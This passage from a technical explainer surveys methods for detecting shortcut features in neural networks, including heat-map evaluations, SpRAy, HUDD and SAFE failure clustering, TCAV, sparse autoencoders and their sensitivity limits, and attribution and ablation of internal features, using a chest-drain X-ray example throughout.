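| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

A bright tag on a heat map is weak evidence that the network uses the tag. The flawed network's maps resemble the ideal map at least moderately, which gives some help to a reviewer who already suspects the tag, but the maps of the sound network, which ignores the tag, resemble it too. On the dog photographs, the sound network's gradient maps came even closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the flawed network's did (0.71). Part of the resemblance may come from large dark areas that the maps share, which SSIM also counts. Guided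 Backprop has the highest value in every column, as one would expect if it traces edges, because a printed tag has sharp ones.

The last column represents a reviewer who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at films without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that she would not detect the problem from the maps. This is clearest for Guided Backprop, whose maps were much the same for both networks. The other methods' maps differed more between the two networks, but maps from two sound networks might differ just as much, and a reviewer normally has no sound copy for comparison.

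None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. A heat map can mark the blurred background, but it doesn't show that the background's sharpness affects the network's output.

The same team asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and some saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much the output depends on a feature the user has defined in advance. A control group saw only the predictions. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and did not tell the other.

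Participants who did not know about the shortcuts gave flawed networks a median rating of 3 when they used SmoothGrad maps and 4 when they saw only predictions. With the maps, they rated sound networks 4. The maps may have made people somewhat more cautious, but a 3 is the middle of the scale and not a rejection. Participants who used the maps did no better when they were told about possible shortcuts, and their median for flawed networks was still 3. Only the participants who had this information and used TCAV rejected the flawed networks, with a median of 2.

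*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may effectively detect unknown shortcuts. It also notes that researchers have no agreed way to compare explanation methods, which makes the disagreement hard to settle.

A small test of Grad-CAM, which the 2022 experiments did not include, looks more favourable to heat maps. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes a network trained to tell cats from cars on 300 small photographs of each. Every car in the training set had a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in its top left corner. The network scored 98.0% on marked test images and 63.0% on clean ones, so it had clearly learned to use the square. A network trained without squares scored 86.5% on clean images and 83.5% on marked ones. The test then counted how often the brightest point of each map fell within the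 square's position:

| Network | Test images | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without squares | marked | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with squares | marked | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with squares | clean | 56% | 92% |

The square covers about 2% of the image, so the figures for the flawed network are far above chance. On clean images, Grad-CAM peaked in the corner 92% of the time although the square was absent. Birchfield takes this as a reason to trust Grad-CAM more than the plain gradient when the shortcut is not visible.

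However, only someone who already knows about the square can make this count. The test checked one region of 25 pixels, chosen because the square had been there in training. A reviewer who had never heard of the square would see a heat map that highlights an empty corner of a car photograph, and could as easily blame the method as the network. To find the cause, she would have to notice the same corner highlighted in many pictures, then guess that the training images had a marker there that these pictures lack.

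The square is also unusually easy to find because it never moves. Chest drains run differently in different patients, so the peaks would not cluster in one place. Birchfield concedes that such tools can expose a shortcut "only if you know to check". This is also a single small experiment, from a textbook that, according to its preface, an AI model distilled from course notes. The code is public, so others can repeat the experiment.

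### Sorting maps into groups

A bright corner is easier to notice when many maps that share it are side by side. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), developed by Lapuschkin and colleagues, computes an LRP map for each image of a class, shrinks the maps to the same size and shape, and automatically groups those with similar patterns. The grouping algorithm also produces a series of eigenvalues, in which a large jump indicates clearly separate groups. The reviewer then looks at the groups.

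Their best-known result comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a copyright tag. The classifier that exploited the tag was a Fisher vector model, an older kind of image classifier that is not a neural network. SpRAy divided its maps for "horse" into four groups:

- a horse and rider
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
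- the tag in upright pictures
- the tag in wide pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues then confirmed that the classifier used the tag. Cutting it out of horse pictures lowered the "horse" score considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected a neural network fine-tuned on the same collection.

For this class, a person had four groups to interpret instead of a map for every picture. The aeroplanes are better evidence than the horses that SpRAy can find unsuspected flaws, because inspection of individual maps had already revealed the tag in the horse pictures. The neural network accepted only square images, so software padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had looked through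 heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. SpRAy showed that the aeroplane maps fell into clearly separate groups, which led the researchers to the padding. Changing how the software padded the images then strongly affected the output.

Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy summarises a classifier's strategies without any human interaction. The grouping is automatic, but a person had to look at the groups to see that one concerned hurdles and another concerned a tag, and to decide whether either was legitimate evidence for a horse.

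The groups also do not match features one to one. The tag accounted for two groups, presumably because shrinking upright and wide pictures to the same shape puts it in different places. Chest drains could spread over many groups for the same reason, while a drain and the lung edge beside it might share one. The grouping would then not help the reviewer tell which of the two the network used.

### Sorting failures in safety engineering

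Safety standards require makers of car components to identify the situations in which a system may be unsafe, which gives them a reason to group images. Fahmy and colleagues developed a tool called HUDD with IEE, a company that makes sensors for monitoring drivers. For each test image that a network got wrong, HUDD computes LRP relevance for the neurons in the network's internal layers as well as for the pixels. It measures the distance between the maps of each pair of images, merges the closest into clusters step by step, and keeps the layer that gives the tightest clusters.

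*HUDD* (2022), which presents the tool, reports experiments in which 506 to 5,371 failure images formed 11 to 20 clusters. Engineers typically inspect a subset of each cluster. At five images per cluster, an engineer would look at 55 to 100 images in all.

The figure of five comes from SAFE, a later tool by some of the same researchers. Attaoui and colleagues say that five randomly chosen images are enough to see what a cluster has in common. At five images per cluster, engineers had to inspect between 1.07% and 26.15% of the failure images, with a median of 5.12%. (The paper gives no unit, but these are almost certainly percentages.) At the median, engineers would inspect about 51 of every 1,000 failure images.

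HUDD can play the images of a cluster as an animation at 100 a minute, so an engineer could look through even 5,371 failure images in less than an hour. The clusters are useful mainly because they group images that probably share a cause, even when that cause is so rare that an engineer might otherwise overlook it.

What that cause is remains for the engineer to work out. Fahmy and colleagues show five clusters of eye images from the gaze network:

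| What the images have in common | What has to change |
|---|---|
| Pupil barely visible because the face is in an unlikely position | The simulator that generated the images |
| Pupil barely visible because the eye is closed | The list of possible answers |
| Gaze close to the border between two directions (two clusters) | The training set, which needs more such images |
| Eye looking straight ahead | The list of possible answers, which lacks this direction |

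Neither the distance between two maps nor the network's wrong answers distinguish a closed eye from a missing answer. Images in the last cluster failed for the same reason but received different wrong answers, and some of them received the same wrong answer as images in one of the two borderline clusters, which failed for a different reason. Some clusters have no clear common cause.

Fahmy and colleagues maintain that the inspection requires no particular skill, but they printed the gaze angle on each image to make the causes easier to see. The angle came from the simulator, and a photograph taken in a real car would not include it. To understand the cluster of eyes looking straight ahead, an engineer also has to know that "straight ahead" is not one of the network's eight possible answers. Someone then has to judge how likely each situation is on the road and whether it could lead to an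 accident.

SAFE does not use heat maps, partly because comparing them takes a lot of computation. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) notes that the computation increases when layers have thousands of neurons and there are hundreds of failures to process. SAFE passes each failure image through a separate network trained on ImageNet, reduces the resulting 4,096 numbers to 256, and uses these to cluster the images. This took 2.5 to 3.5 minutes, compared with 16 to 65 minutes for HUDD.

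SAFE's clusters were also better. The researchers had listed simulator settings at which errors were likely, such as a gaze angle on the border between two directions. For the gaze network, SAFE's clusters covered 92% of these settings and HUDD's covered 71%. The figures were 64% and 50% for a drowsiness detector, and 80% and 60% for a network that estimates how the head is turned. These figures do not show whether engineers can name the causes of the errors, but they suggest that much of the benefit comes from the grouping and that heat maps are not essential to it.

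Without heat maps, though, the clusters are based only on features that another network extracts from the failed images. Suppose a drowsiness detector often fails on drivers with sunglasses. SAFE may well group those drivers together, but they also tend to sit in bright light, and the cluster would not show whether the sunglasses or the light caused the failures.

HUDD and SAFE also have the same blind spot as a review of errors by hand. Both start from the images that a network got wrong, so they would leave out films that it classified correctly because of a chest drain.

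## Extracting a list of features from a network

A tool has to work from the network's activations to find shortcuts behind right answers as well as wrong ones. One layer's activations for one film are a long row of numbers, and someone has to choose how to divide that row into units before a reviewer can judge anything. The units can be single neurons, patterns that match a feature somebody has named, or patterns that an algorithm finds on its own. A feature that matches none of the chosen units cannot appear on the list.

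### Single neurons

Neurons are the cheapest unit, because the network already consists of them. The ImageNet review by Singla and colleagues used them, and people worked out from images what each one responded to. Network Dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues published in 2017, automates that step. It requires images in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. For each neuron, it marks the image regions where the activation is unusually high and compares them with the outlines:

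overlap = area in both regions ÷ area in at least one of them

Suppose a neuron marks 200 pixels, the outlined lamps in the same images cover 300, and 100 pixels are in both. The overlap is the 100 shared pixels divided by the 400 pixels in either area, or 0.25. The neuron counts as a lamp detector if this overlap exceeds a fixed threshold and no other outlined feature overlaps more with the neuron's pixels. The outlines take a lot of work to make. If nobody has outlined any chest drains, a neuron that responds to them gets no label or a wrong one.

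The bigger problem is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. As Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, researchers first hoped to use neurons as the units of explanation, but too many were polysemantic. If one neuron responds to both drains and lung edges, it can't be correctly classified as either "core" or "spurious".

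According to the superposition hypothesis, which is the usual explanation, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations across many neurons. Each neuron therefore helps represent several features.

Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, give an idea of how few neurons stand for one thing. They studied TabPFN, a network for data in tables, on records from an emergency department, and used diagnosis codes as features. For each neuron and diagnosis they computed the saliency, which measures how closely the two go together on a scale from 0 to 1, and the selectivity:

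selectivity = saliency for this diagnosis ÷ sum of saliencies for all diagnoses

A neuron with a saliency of 0.3 for heart failure and 0.1 for each of three other diagnoses has a selectivity of 0.5 for heart failure. Fewer than 1% of the neurons, at most 46 out of 4,608 (192 from each of TabPFN's 24 layers), were both salient and selective to a statistically significant degree. The true share may be higher, because the statistical test was strict and one of the four tasks had only 352 training records. But selectivity covers only the diagnoses on the list, so a neuron that passes the test may still respond to something else.

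Neurons are still a possible choice of unit. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite recent work that traced computations in language models through single neurons, and they take it as a warning that learned units are not the only option.

### Features named in advance

If the reviewer can name the feature, she can search for its direction across all the neurons at once. The probe in the X-ray example did this, but it needed a few hundred labelled films for one feature.

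TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts in the same way. The user collects films with drains and a set of random films, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The direction in which the classifier's "drain" score rises fastest is the concept activation vector. TCAV then takes the films of one class and computes, for each, whether a small step in that direction would raise the class score:

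TCAV score = films for which the step raises the class score ÷ all films of the class

If the step raises the "collapsed lung" score for 80 out of 100 films, the TCAV score is 0.8. Any set of images yields some vector, even a meaningless one, so users repeat the calculation with random sets to find out whether 0.8 is unusual. (Whether such a slope shows that the output depends on drains is a separate matter.)

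Feature-Guided Analysis looks for an explicit rule instead of a direction. The user labels images for a feature, and the algorithm records the neurons' activations on each image. It then trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits on single activations, to predict whether the feature is present. Every path through the tree is a rule, such as:

neuron 15 of layer 2 ≤ 0.68 and neuron 9 of layer 2 ≤ 0.34 → feature present

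The algorithm discards every path that includes any training image without the feature, and keeps the remaining path that covers the most images as its rule. Precision and recall measure how well this rule identifies the feature in new images. Precision is the share of images satisfying the rule that show the feature, and recall is the share of images showing the feature that satisfy the rule.

Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, tried to replicate the original study. Its code was not public and one of its networks belonged to Boeing, so they rewrote the algorithm and applied it to other networks:

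| What the network does | Study | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the centre line of a runway | original | 76.7% | 61.9% |
| Finds objects in road scenes | original | 74.3% | 32.1% |
| Reads handwritten digits | replication | 99.6% | 60.3% |
| Sorts tissue images into three lymphomas | replication | 99.4% | 46.1% |

The near-perfect precision in the replication is less impressive than it looks, because its features were the network's own answers, either single digits or lymphomas or groups of them, such as 1, 4 and 7 for "line". Several of the digit rules also largely restate the answer, because they use the layer just before the final output, where each neuron appears to hold the score for one digit. The rule for the digit 5, for example, begins by requiring that neuron 5 exceed 6.68. "Drain present" is not among the answers of a pneumothorax classifier,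 so the road scenes are a better guide to what a reviewer could expect. The road-scene rule for "vehicle parked" had a precision of 71% and a recall of 20%, so it missed four out of five images with a parked vehicle.

Recall also depended heavily on the network. Averaged over the same features, it ranged from 60% to 82% across three digit networks and from 46% to 84% across two lymphoma networks. When Formica and colleagues retrained one digit network for a different software version, recall for "circle" (the digits 0, 6, 8 and 9) rose from 50% to 71%. Part of the reason for low recall must be that images with the same feature end up on several paths through the tree and the method keeps only one. Combining the paths would presumably help, but for now, when a feature's rule does not apply to an image, a reviewer cannot conclude that the image lacks the feature.

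One advantage of rules over directions is that software can try to prove things about them. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the tool that Formica and colleagues adapted. The tool passes a rule to a solver, which tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every input in a region around the images that satisfy the rule. If the proof fails, the tool shrinks the region and tries again, down to a single image if necessary, so a "proven" rule may cover very little. The tool can also look for rules that pick out a network's mistakes. One such rule, for a digit-recognition network, had a precision of 80% and a recall of 30% on new images.

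### Factorised activations

None of this helps a reviewer who has not thought of drains. CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs no labels for features. It cuts the images of one class into crops, runs them through the network and collects the activations of a late layer in a table with one row per crop and one column per neuron. It then approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones:

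activations ≈ amounts × patterns

Each pattern is a combination of neurons, and each amount is how much of a pattern a crop contains. Suppose the layer has three neurons and two of the patterns are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). A crop with activations (2, 3, 2) then contains one unit of each. The reviewer would look at the crops with the largest amounts of each pattern and might find tubes in the crops for one and lung edges in the crops for the other.

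CRAFT requires every number in both tables to be zero or positive. Patterns can therefore only add to the activations, so they tend to resemble parts of the image. The principal components that Neuhaus and colleagues used on ImageNet can cancel one another out and, unlike CRAFT's patterns, must be at right angles to one another. If a pattern still mixes two things, CRAFT takes the crops that contain it and factorises their activations from an earlier layer.

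The method takes little compute, but the user has to run it for each class and choose the number of patterns. Choosing too few puts drains and lung edges in one pattern, because they so often occur together, while choosing too many splits the drain into several. The same table can also have more than one good factorisation, so a second run may produce different patterns. The method also requires that the layer's activations not be negative, which rules out many layers of language models.

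### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to reproduce the activations of the first from a small number of ingredients. It can learn one large dictionary of patterns for everything the network processes, instead of a short list for each class. Its encoder turns the activations x into a list of strengths f, one for each entry in the dictionary, and its decoder turns the strengths back into activations x̂:

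f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term grows with the strengths, so it pushes most of them to zero, and λ controls how strongly.

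A dictionary can hold more features than the layer has neurons. In an invented example, a layer has two neurons and its dictionary has three features, which are "drain" in the direction (1, 0), "lung edge" in the direction (0, 1) and "R marker" in the direction (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same numbers as weights, the constants are zero, and λ is 0.1. A film with a drain of strength 2 and a lung edge of strength 1 has activations (2, 1). The encoder computes 2 for the drain, 1 for the lung edge and 2 × (−0.6) + 1 × (−0.8) = −2 for the marker, which ReLU turns into 0.

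| Film shows | Activations | Drain | Lung edge | Marker | Decoder output | Error + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drain 2, lung edge 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | (2, 1) | 0 + 0.3 |
| marker 5 | (−3, −4) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (−3, −4) | 0 + 0.5 |
| drain 2, marker 5 | (−1, −4) | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | (−2.28, −3.04) | 2.56 + 0.38 |

Both neurons in this example are polysemantic. Drains raise the first neuron's activation, lung edges raise the second's, and markers lower both. The dictionary still separates the features in the first two films. In the third, the drain is missing from the list because the marker pushes the activations in the opposite direction. The scheme works only if features that interfere with each other rarely occur together. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons and so much more room for features, but their dictionaries are also many times larger.

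The SAE is trained without labels for drains or markers. Training produces numbered entries, which a person or a language model then has to name from the inputs that activate them. Each entry is therefore only a candidate for a feature.

The penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that are present. Newer designs limit the number of active entries in other ways. TopK keeps the k highest-scoring entries for each input and sets the rest to zero, BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a cut-off for each entry.

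Training an SAE takes little computing time, at least for small language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained each SAE on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Reviewing the entries by hand takes much longer. Their dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, had 73,728 entries each. At the 45 seconds per task of the ImageNet review, one person would need about 920 hours to look at every entry once. Only 80 to 320 entries are active on any one token, so a reviewer who starts from particular inputs has a shorter, but still long, list.

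### When to use a probe and when a dictionary

A reviewer who already suspects that the network relies on drains should train a probe. Unsupervised methods such as CRAFT or an SAE, which need no labels, are for finding features she does not suspect.

Direct evidence supports the first part of this advice. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes trained on SAE entries with ordinary probes across a large collection of labelled datasets and found no consistent advantage for the SAEs. In the same year, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that ordinary probes did better than SAEs on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot. The team gave SAE research a lower priority as a result.

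This is roughly what one would expect, because an SAE reproduces the activations imperfectly. An ordinary probe can use everything in the layer, but a probe trained on the SAE's entries can't use whatever information about drains the SAE loses. The dictionary also may not contain a single entry for the feature in question. When Korznikov and colleagues picked the single best entry for properties such as a text's sentiment or a person's profession, it predicted the property with an accuracy of about 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

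Defenders of SAEs have since answered that these are the wrong tests. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a 2025 position paper, largely concedes that SAEs are weaker for acting on features one can already name, and argues that their value lies in finding features nobody has named. The distinction is sensible, and the search by Neuhaus and colleagues supports it for image classifiers. They found bird feeders without any labels for them, though they used principal components instead of an SAE. But the argument assumes that the dictionary contains the unexpected feature, which is doubtful for rare features.

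Probes are a poor choice for finding the neurons most closely tied to a feature. Knauer and colleagues tried to find these neurons for each diagnosis using sparse probes, which are limited to a few neurons. The probes missed the most selective neuron-diagnosis pairs, and Knauer and colleagues conclude that finding them requires searching every pair. A probe can detect a feature well without identifying the best neurons for it, because many different sets of neurons carry enough information to detect it.

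The two approaches combine easily. If an SAE finds an entry that seems to correspond to drains, the reviewer can label a few hundred films and train a probe on them. The resulting detector does not depend on how well the SAE entry matches drains.

### Different dictionaries, different lists

Leask and colleagues show that the dictionary size chosen when training an SAE changes which features end up on the list. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. They then added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. An entry carried information the smaller dictionary lacked if adding it improved the reconstruction, and duplicated something already there if the reconstruction got worse.

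Testing every combination of entries would have taken far too long, so they compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They called an entry novel if its similarity to every entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, because adding such entries mostly improved that dictionary. Of the 1,536 entries in the larger dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the 768-entry one. For example, the larger dictionary had an entry for the phrase "make sure", while the closest entries in the smaller one had a similarity of only about 0.3. A reviewer with only the smaller dictionary would have no way of noticing that such entries were missing.

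The long lists have a different flaw: training favours entries that combine features. In the invented layer, a film with a drain of strength 3 and a lung edge of strength 4 has activations (3, 4). The three-entry dictionary represents these with two entries, for a penalty of 0.7. A larger dictionary could add an entry for "drain beside a lung edge" in the direction (0.6, 0.8). At strength 5, that entry alone reproduces the activations just as well, with a penalty of 0.5. Training a larger dictionary therefore tends to produce an entry that combines a shortcut, the drain, with legitimate evidence, the lung edge.

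To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the entries in a 49,152-entry dictionary. The second SAE split each direction into about four ingredients. For example, it split an entry for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The breakdown is partial, since the ingredients accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. But given descriptions of an entry's ingredients, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) likewise reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy in SAEs.

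Splitting is a particular problem for a reviewer who looks only at the top of the list. If "drain" is split into "drain with lung edge", "drain on a portable film" and "drain with wires", each entry contributes less on average than a single drain entry would. All three could fall below a cut-off of five features per class, although together they matter more than any single feature above it.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, by Paulo and Belrose (2025), reports that even SAEs of the same size end up with different sets of entries when they differ only in their random starting values. An entry that appears in one run and not in the next may still correspond to something real, just as a second search of ImageNet found real shortcuts that the first had missed. So if a reviewer's only list has no entry for drains, she cannot conclude that the network ignores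 them. She can train two or three SAEs of different sizes and compare them. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one to suit the task, though they tested only two fairly small language models.

### Entries that miss inputs

Even if "drain" is in the dictionary, the entry may stay at zero on some films that show a drain. Reviewers can easily overlook this because they usually look at the inputs that activate an entry, and those all fit its label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) reports how often entries in language models miss inputs they should activate on. For each entry, the researchers collected 15 texts that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten more of the same kind. The entry's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

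The new texts may have failed to activate the entry because they differed in kind from the originals. To check this, people compared the two without knowing each text's source. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the entry as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. The failures are therefore mostly due to the entries rather than the new texts.

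In a dictionary with a million entries for Gemma-2-2B, most of the entries tested did well on new texts. Of 1,347 entries with a high score for interpretability, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those responded to at most a fifth. Tian and colleagues write that "many" interpretable entries have poor sensitivity, which overstates this result. The entries they couldn't test may matter more. They started with 10,000 and had to drop 79%, either because the entry was too rare to supply 15 examples or because it failed to respond to shortened versions of its own examples. Little is known about the dropped entries, and an entry for a rare shortcut would be among them.

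Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million entries compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. One known cause is absorption. If a dictionary has entries for both "mathematics" and "algebra", training reduces the penalty by leaving "mathematics" at zero whenever "algebra" is active.

Suppose a drain entry has a sensitivity of 0.86, and a reviewer uses it to sort 1,000 films with a drain and 1,000 without. Even if the entry never fires on a film without a drain, 140 of the films with one end up in her "no drain" group and make up 12% of it. If the network relies on drains, its accuracy in that group will be higher than its true accuracy on films without a drain.

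Huang and colleagues found the problem concentrated in rarer entries. They studied TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether an entry that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. Common entries nearly always did. For those active on only 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the result depended on k, the number of entries that the SAE keeps per input:

| Entries kept (k) | Sensitivity of rare entries |
|---|---|
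| 32 | 0.645 |
| 64 | 0.591 |
| 128 | 0.497 |

The size of the dictionary made almost no difference once k was fixed. Rare entries tend to score just above the cut-off, so a slight change in wording can push them below it. In one case, an entry ranked last of the 128 that the SAE kept, and it fell to 155th after the paraphrase. Entries closest to the cut-off dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. A larger k made the reconstruction more accurate, so someone who tunes an SAE by its reconstruction error would make these dropouts more common without noticing.

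They also tried to repair this by adding a loss term that penalises the SAE when an entry active on a text falls towards the cut-off on a paraphrase of that text. On texts not used to design the repair, sensitivity for rare entries rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss in reconstruction, but nearly half of the cases were still missed. The repair helped slightly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where sensitivity was already 0.93, and not at all on Gemma-2-9B.

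Tian and colleagues found that SAEs with more active entries had higher average sensitivity, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite for rare entries. Differences in method could explain this. Tian and colleagues averaged over all the entries they could test, and used new texts on the same theme instead of paraphrases. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over a whole text before applying the SAE, which had learned from single tokens, so their absolute figures may not apply to ordinary use. Some entries may also respond to a particular wording, in which case they should stop activating when the text is paraphrased. Reviewers cannot yet know which setting gives the most dependable entries.

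### What a random dictionary can do

A list can also look convincing although the entries owe little to training, much as some heat maps did when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network. Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar check on SAEs. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another they fixed the encoder's weights at random, so that chance largely determined which inputs activate an entry. These are their results for Gemma-2-2B:

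| Measure | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the best single entry for a known property | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Success in editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Training clearly matters for reconstruction and editing but hardly matters for finding an entry that matches a known property. This is probably because, among 73,728 random directions, a few will correlate with sentiment by chance. A reviewer who searches a dictionary for "drain" and finds an entry that fits moderately well has therefore learned little about how the network works.

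The paper's headline comparison gives interpretability scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs, but the baseline that comes this close is only partly random. Each of its directions starts at random and may then move as long as its cosine similarity with the starting point stays at 0.8 or more. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore turn until its similarity with the feature is 0.6, far more than two random directions normally have in a layer with thousands of neurons. With a truly random encoder, only about 30% of entries reached an interpretability score above 0.7. The figures support a criticism of the measures, not a verdict against SAEs, which is also how Korznikov and colleagues present their results.

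Their experiment with artificial data gives stronger reason to doubt that the list is complete. They invented 3,200 features, mixed about 20 of them at a time into 100 artificial activations, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 entries. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Given the frequencies used, a feature generally had to be present in roughly 3% of samples for the three weaker designs to recover it, and in roughly 0.1% for TopK.

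These limits apply to the artificial data and will differ in a real network. But three of the four designs would have missed a feature like a watermark that appears in 2% of the images. TopK would probably have found it, but Huang and colleagues saw rarer entries drop out with TopK when the wording changed.

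## Testing which features the output depends on

A feature on the list may have no effect on the output, like the letter "R" in the X-ray example. To find out which features matter, a reviewer can estimate their effects from gradients, switch them off inside the network, or change them in the input. Using gradients takes the least effort, and changing the input usually takes the most.

### Estimating effects from gradients

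The gradient methods behind heat maps also work on internal features. The calculation simply stops at a layer inside the network instead of going on to the pixels. For a feature with activation a and an output score y:

gradient times activation = a × ∂y/∂a

Multiplying a feature's activation by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation estimates how far the score would fall without the feature, assuming that the score keeps changing at its current rate as the activation drops to 0. If the drain feature has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.2. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for every feature in the layer.

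The assumption holds exactly in the layer just before the output, because the class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. Singla and colleagues chose neurons for the ImageNet review by multiplying activation by weight, which is the same calculation averaged over a class.

In earlier layers the rate can change along the way. Integrated gradients allows for this by averaging the gradient over a series of steps:

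integrated gradients = (a − a₀) × average of ∂y/∂a between the baseline and the actual activations

Here a₀ is the feature's value at the baseline, often zero. The results for all features add up to the difference between the actual and baseline scores, so the reviewer learns how much of it to credit to each feature. With 50 steps, the method takes about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient.

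*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which also compares the input with a reference, but in a single backward pass. It can credit a feature even where the gradient is zero. The user has to choose the reference, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) describes as a typical, uninformative background value. Zero is a natural choice for a drain feature, but there is no obvious choice for a neuron that is never at zero on ordinary films.

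None of these numbers shows where in the image the feature is. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) adds a heat map for each feature. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues built it on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). CRP pauses LRP's backward pass at a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every filter but one to zero, and then continues to the pixels.

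Suppose a score of 0.9, traced back to a layer, splits into 0.5 for tubes, 0.3 for lung edges and 0.1 for the marker. Tracing only the 0.5 back to the pixels produces a heat map for the tube, whose pixel values add up to 0.5. An ordinary heat map is the sum of the maps for all three features, so a bright patch on it could come from either the tube or the lung edge.

CRP can also distinguish features whose activations look the same. Achtibat and colleagues found four filters in one network that all respond to buttons. On a picture of a remote control, the two filters for round buttons contributed to the output "remote control", the filter for keyboard layouts counted against it, and the fourth contributed nothing although it was active. On a picture of a laptop, the signs of these contributions were nearly reversed. For this reason, they also choose each filter's example images by relevance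 instead of activation.

SemanticLens uses CRP for its relevance scores, but Dreyer and colleagues had no version of CRP for vision transformers and used an approximation when cropping example images. A more general limit is that CRP divides up relevance by a rule, without removing any feature to measure the effect. If CRP credits the tube with 0.5 of an output of 0.9, the output without the tube need not be 0.4.

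### Switching a feature off

Ablation measures that directly. The reviewer runs the network again with the feature set to zero:

effect of ablation = y with the feature − y with the feature set to zero

The result shows whether the network would have produced the same score without the feature. Testing each feature on each input takes an extra forward pass, so testing a layer of 2,048 neurons takes 2,048 passes per film. With an SAE, the reviewer can skip every entry that is inactive on the film, because its activation is already zero and removing it would change nothing.

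Attribution and ablation work well together because attribution can pick out the few features worth removing. Achtibat and colleagues combined them on an ImageNet photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. CRP identified filters that respond to white strokes in lettering. They then set the 20 most relevant filters for the watermark to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence. The filters had helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive. Achtibat and colleagues take this as confirmation that the network works correctly on safes without watermarks, but one photograph is weak evidence for such a general claim.

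They also looked for other classes in which one of these filters was relevant. It responded to similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers, some of them faint enough to overlook easily. But it also responded to the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spiders' webs, which are legitimate evidence. Deleting the filter altogether could therefore make the network worse at recognising pumas. As with the mountain neuron in the ImageNet review, the reviewer has to test and judge the filter separately for each class.

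### Two features that do the same job

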